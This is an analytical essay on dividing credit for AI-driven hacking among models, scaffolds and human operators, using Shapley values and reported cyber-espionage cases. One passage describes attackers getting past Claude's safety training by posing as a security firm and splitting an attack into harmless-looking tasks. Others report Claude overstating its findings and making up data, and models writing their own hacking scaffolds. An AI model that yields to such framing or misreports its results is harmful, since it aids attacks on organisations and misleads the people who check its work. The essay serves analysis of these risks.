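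Erosion reduces the credit that both the scaffold and the upgrade receive. Alone, the scaffold adds 20 points and the upgrade adds 50, but together they add 60 rather than 70. The 10-point difference comes from successes that either one could have supplied, and it equals the erosion in the table. The Shapley value divides this difference equally, subtracting 5 points from each.

This equal deduction rests on a judgment about fair shares, and no experiment on AI agents could show whether that judgment is correct. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes the Shapley value as "usually viewed as a good normative answer" to the question of what each member of a group should receive. It is justified as the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate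 projects can be added together. Someone who cared less about the last condition could divide the 60 points in proportion to what each side adds alone. The scaffold would then get about 17 points instead of 15, and the model about 43 instead of 45.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *The Shapley Value* gives a simple example of why dividing credit requires a convention. If a group achieves nothing unless every member takes part, each member can truthfully say that the whole result depended on them, but they can't all receive full credit. Hacking can work the same way. Claude Sonnet 3.5 achieved nothing on one simulated network with only a shell and succeeded with the Incalmo toolkit. Incalmo can do nothing without a model, so the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

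The split also depends on what counts as a separate contributor. Suppose an attack needs a model and both the exploits and the command system in a toolkit. If the toolkit counts as one contributor, it and the model each get half the credit. If the exploits and the command system count separately, each of the three gets a third, so the scaffold's share rises to two thirds even though the system hasn't changed.

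The choice of older model also matters. Suppose the comparison starts from a more recent model that scores 60% in the general agent and 75% in the engineered scaffold. The final system still scores 90%, but the scaffold is credited with 12.5 of the 30 points gained, or 42%, compared with 25% before. *Diversity and its causes* recounts a similar argument by the geneticist Richard Lewontin about dividing the variation in a trait between genes and environment. Lewontin pointed out that the shares depend on which genotypes and environments are in the population researchers sample. A scaffold's share likewise depends on which models and tasks researchers choose.

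A Shapley value is an average, so it can also hide large effects that cancel out. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues that tested all four combinations of model and scaffold, the security scaffold EnIGMA raised GPT-4.1's score by 11.7 points, which doubled its successes. It lowered GPT-5.1's score by the same amount, which removed more than a third of its successes. EnIGMA's Shapley value is therefore zero, and the model upgrade gets credit for the entire gain of 10 points. Anyone who publishes a Shapley value should also publish the four scores behind it.

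### What erosion would change

If scaffolds lose their advantage, people can credit models with the kind of results that used to depend on human engineering, but the credit for earlier results stays the same. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to exploit the old FreeBSD flaw, and Mythos Preview later exploited it without that guidance. Mythos Preview deserves more of the credit for its exploit than Opus 4.6 does for the earlier one, which the people who guided Opus 4.6 still share.

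Credit depends on what would have happened without a given contribution, using the models available at the time. A company that sells a scaffold therefore can't use its successes with an older model to show what the scaffold adds today. A model developer also can't claim credit for those successes by showing that its newest model can repeat them without the scaffold.

In the invented table, the second claim, that a success would survive without the scaffold, is true more often for the newer model. Suppose that the general agent solves only tasks that the engineered scaffold also solves. Then 30 of the older model's 50 successes in the scaffold (60%) would survive its removal, compared with 80 of the newer model's 90 (89%). Someone who knew nothing else about one of the newer model's successes could reasonably guess that it didn't need the scaffold, and would be wrong about one time in nine.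 The guess would be riskier for an unusually hard task, because those are probably the tasks on which the scaffold still matters.

Which number to use often depends on the purpose. A customer deciding whether to keep paying for the scaffold should look at the 10 points it adds to the current model. A historian explaining how scores rose from 30% to 90% would follow the order of events, which gives the scaffold 20 points if engineers built it before the model upgrade. The average of 15 points suits cases where there is no reason to prefer either order, such as splitting a prize between two teams.

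### The 80 to 90% in Anthropic's espionage report

The most widely quoted figure for an AI's share of a hacking operation comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The attacks succeeded in a handful of cases. The group had built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks, assigned these to copies of Claude, tracked progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next.

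Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", such as scanning networks, testing weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic calls these decisions strategic, so the percentage excludes them.

The report puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". This and the AI's 80 to 90% of tactical work add up to 100% only if total effort and tactical work are the same thing. Anthropic's summary post with the same title drops the distinction and gives the AI 80 to 90% "of the campaign". It also puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six in each attack, and counting only those decisions would make the human share 100%.

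Dividing credit by time gives yet another result. In one example from the full report, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and the human spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the shortest human times go with the shortest Claude times, and the longest with the longest, people contributed about 3 to 5% of the total time.

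None of these figures clearly includes the work of building the framework. Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's speed, the number of requests and patterns of activity. It acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so it would have missed any programming or planning the operators did elsewhere. The estimate is therefore more believable as a description of who carried out the steps than as a division of credit for the campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security experts were sceptical of the estimate.

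The campaign's evidence on the three claims is mixed. Humans acted during the attacks, though rarely. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from a policy think tank, argues that Claude Code could not have run such an operation without custom scaffolding to link the stages and use security tools. That is plausible for the models of 2025, but the memo does not report a test. A year later, models given only an objective and a standard set of tools were getting through AISI's hardest simulated network.

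This scaffold also helped get past Claude's safety training. The operators posed as employees of a security company and gave Claude tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Without the scaffold, Claude might have refused the work even if it had the skill to do it. Testing Claude without the scaffold could therefore lead evaluators to credit the scaffold with ability that the model already had.

The evidence on who supplied the decisive ideas is weaker. Anthropic reports that Claude found weaknesses by itself and wrote code to exploit them. However, the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and their custom code mostly connected these tools to Claude. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here", according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database. If he is right, the operation may have involved few new ideas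 to credit to anyone. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so people had to check what it reported.

Anthropic's own researchers later stressed the human contribution. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The espionage group received the highest possible risk score, 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many attack techniques as its 30. According to Guru and colleagues, the group's scaffolding set it apart.

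This is compatible with the AI doing most of the work. All 832 accounts used Claude, so access to it can't explain why one group was so much more dangerous than the rest. The explanation has to come from something that varied between them, such as what people built around the model. In a comparison between groups with the same scaffold and different models, the model would explain the differences instead. This is Lewontin's point again. (The risk scores are also partly a matter of judgement, and one of their three components is how much the model contributed.)

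The operators' scaffolding soon became less unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of the scaffolding. An attacker who uses one still depends on the engineering of the people who built it.

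### Scaffolds that models write

The discussion so far has assumed that people write the scaffold. If a model writes it instead, the scaffold could keep its advantage over a general agent while people's share of the credit falls.

Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to adapt its earlier harnesses to the model's strengths, and it advises other companies to start by asking a model for help. But the main design principles came from what its staff learned by running the work at scale. For example, they found that a model reasons better when separate agents check whether code is faulty and whether an attacker could reach the fault. Cloudflare does not compare the harness before and after Mythos Preview's changes, so the model's contribution could be anything from minor cleanup to a major improvement.

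The rewriting loop that produced GCAI, the small scaffold from Alias Robotics, is easier to divide into parts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a loop in which a language model rewrites the scaffold's code, then a program compiles the new version and tests it on practice tasks from Cybench. The loop keeps the new version only if it beats the best score so far. Each rewrite focuses on one of eight themes, such as tool definitions, token use or patterns common in CTF tasks.

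The model wrote the code, but people chose the themes, the practice tasks and the score that determined what counted as an improvement. The share of tasks solved makes up 70% of the score, and bonuses for speed and for using few steps make up 15% each. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a version that solved 3 percentage points fewer tasks could still replace its predecessor if its speed bonus rose by 0.15.

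GCAI solved three more tasks than CAI, the human-built framework it came from. The model may therefore have improved on its starting point, but CAI's low spending limit makes the comparison unreliable. The practice and test tasks also both came from Cybench, so any overlap between them would inflate GCAI's score. Claude Code and Codex, which human engineers had developed over a long time, still did considerably better than GCAI.

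In the clearest experiment on self-improvement, Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, both to solve CTF tasks and to redesign its own scaffold. In each round, the model was given its earlier designs with their scores and wrote a new version of the function that controls each step. The team scored the designs on 54 practice tasks and used another 36 for the final test.

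The search found a design that solved more tasks per attempt than the original human-written one. Progress was noisy because the model saw only each design's overall score, not why it had failed. Wei and colleagues plot the best average found so far, which exaggerates the gain somewhat because it picks the best of several noisy scores. With a small computing budget, the model gained more by revising its prompt after each failure, noting one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try next.

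Wei and colleagues ruled out help from experts or stronger models because outside knowledge would make it harder to tell what the model itself contributed. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can improve a hacking scaffold without being told how to hack. It still depended on people, who had made the CTF tasks and their flags, written the first scaffold, and told the model to invent new designs rather than adjust old ones. In each round of redesign, testing took about 2 hours of GPU time, while writing the new design took only 0.06 hours. About 97% of the computing therefore went into testing, which would have been impossible without tasks that a program could check.

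The team also trained the model on 33 of its successful runs on the practice tasks, and the retrained model solved more of the test tasks. A scaffold had helped produce those runs, so it contributed to the retrained model. If someone compared the old and new models in a general agent, the model upgrade would get credit for some of what the scaffold had made possible. The Shapley value can't correct for this, because it takes the contributors as given and doesn't account for how one of them shaped another.

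Outside security, model-written scaffolds have done better against human-designed ones. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read full records of successes and failures, not just scores, and then edit another agent's prompts, tools and order of steps. Starting from minimal scaffolds, the system outperformed human-designed agents across four domains, including software engineering. The system found that agents sometimes submitted an empty answer because they had saved their changes in the wrong order. A check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%. Human engineers have traditionally added this kind of fix. The method needs tasks whose results a program can verify, so it may work less well for judging whether a suspected flaw matters to a particular company.

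### Whether human expertise has only moved

One could object that models have not replaced human expertise at all. Experts' knowledge is in the training data, and experts build the environments where models practise. People also choose the targets and sort the findings. On this view, a general agent that succeeds without an engineered scaffold relies on as much human work as before, but that work is harder to see.

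The point about training data is almost certainly true, since models learn from human writing that includes published accounts of vulnerabilities. This affects who deserves credit, but not the scaffold advantage, because the general agent and the engineered scaffold run the same model. The researcher who published a technique years ago may have contributed more to a model's success than the engineer who wrote its latest prompt, although nobody has a practical way to measure that.

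Practice environments are a better example of expertise that has moved from scaffolds to training. Designing a realistic vulnerable network for training a model takes much of the same knowledge as writing a hacking workflow. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these hacking abilities, which suggests that such specialised work isn't always necessary. But general training in programming also uses tasks and tests, and people designed at least some of them.

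Taken far enough, the objection would give people all the credit, since people built the models too. "The model did it" would then never be true, so the phrase couldn't distinguish a run in which an expert guided every step from one in which nobody did. A more useful approach is to identify the human work that stayed the same in a comparison. With the FreeBSD flaw, for example, both models benefited from human-written training data, but only the older one needed guidance during the task.

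Choosing targets has shifted least from people to models, because it was never really part of the scaffold. People chose the targets in the espionage campaign, in AISI's cloud study and in Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software. In the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A suspected Russian espionage group had automated much of the rest. When security products detected its tools, AI agents changed and rebuilt them, and the operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' written instructions. In some of the criminal cases, the people in charge deserve the blame for the attacks but supplied little of the expertise, because they often did not understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI.

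Sorting the findings still takes people a lot of work, as AISI's engineers discovered. According to Cloudflare, models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and someone has to spend time dismissing each doubtful report. Cloudflare also deliberately sets its harness to over-report so that it misses fewer bugs. But this work may shrink as models improve. Mythos Preview made fewer vague reports than earlier models and often supplied a working demonstration, which helped Cloudflare's staff decide faster whether to fix or dismiss a finding. Repairs still needed human attention, because when Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else.
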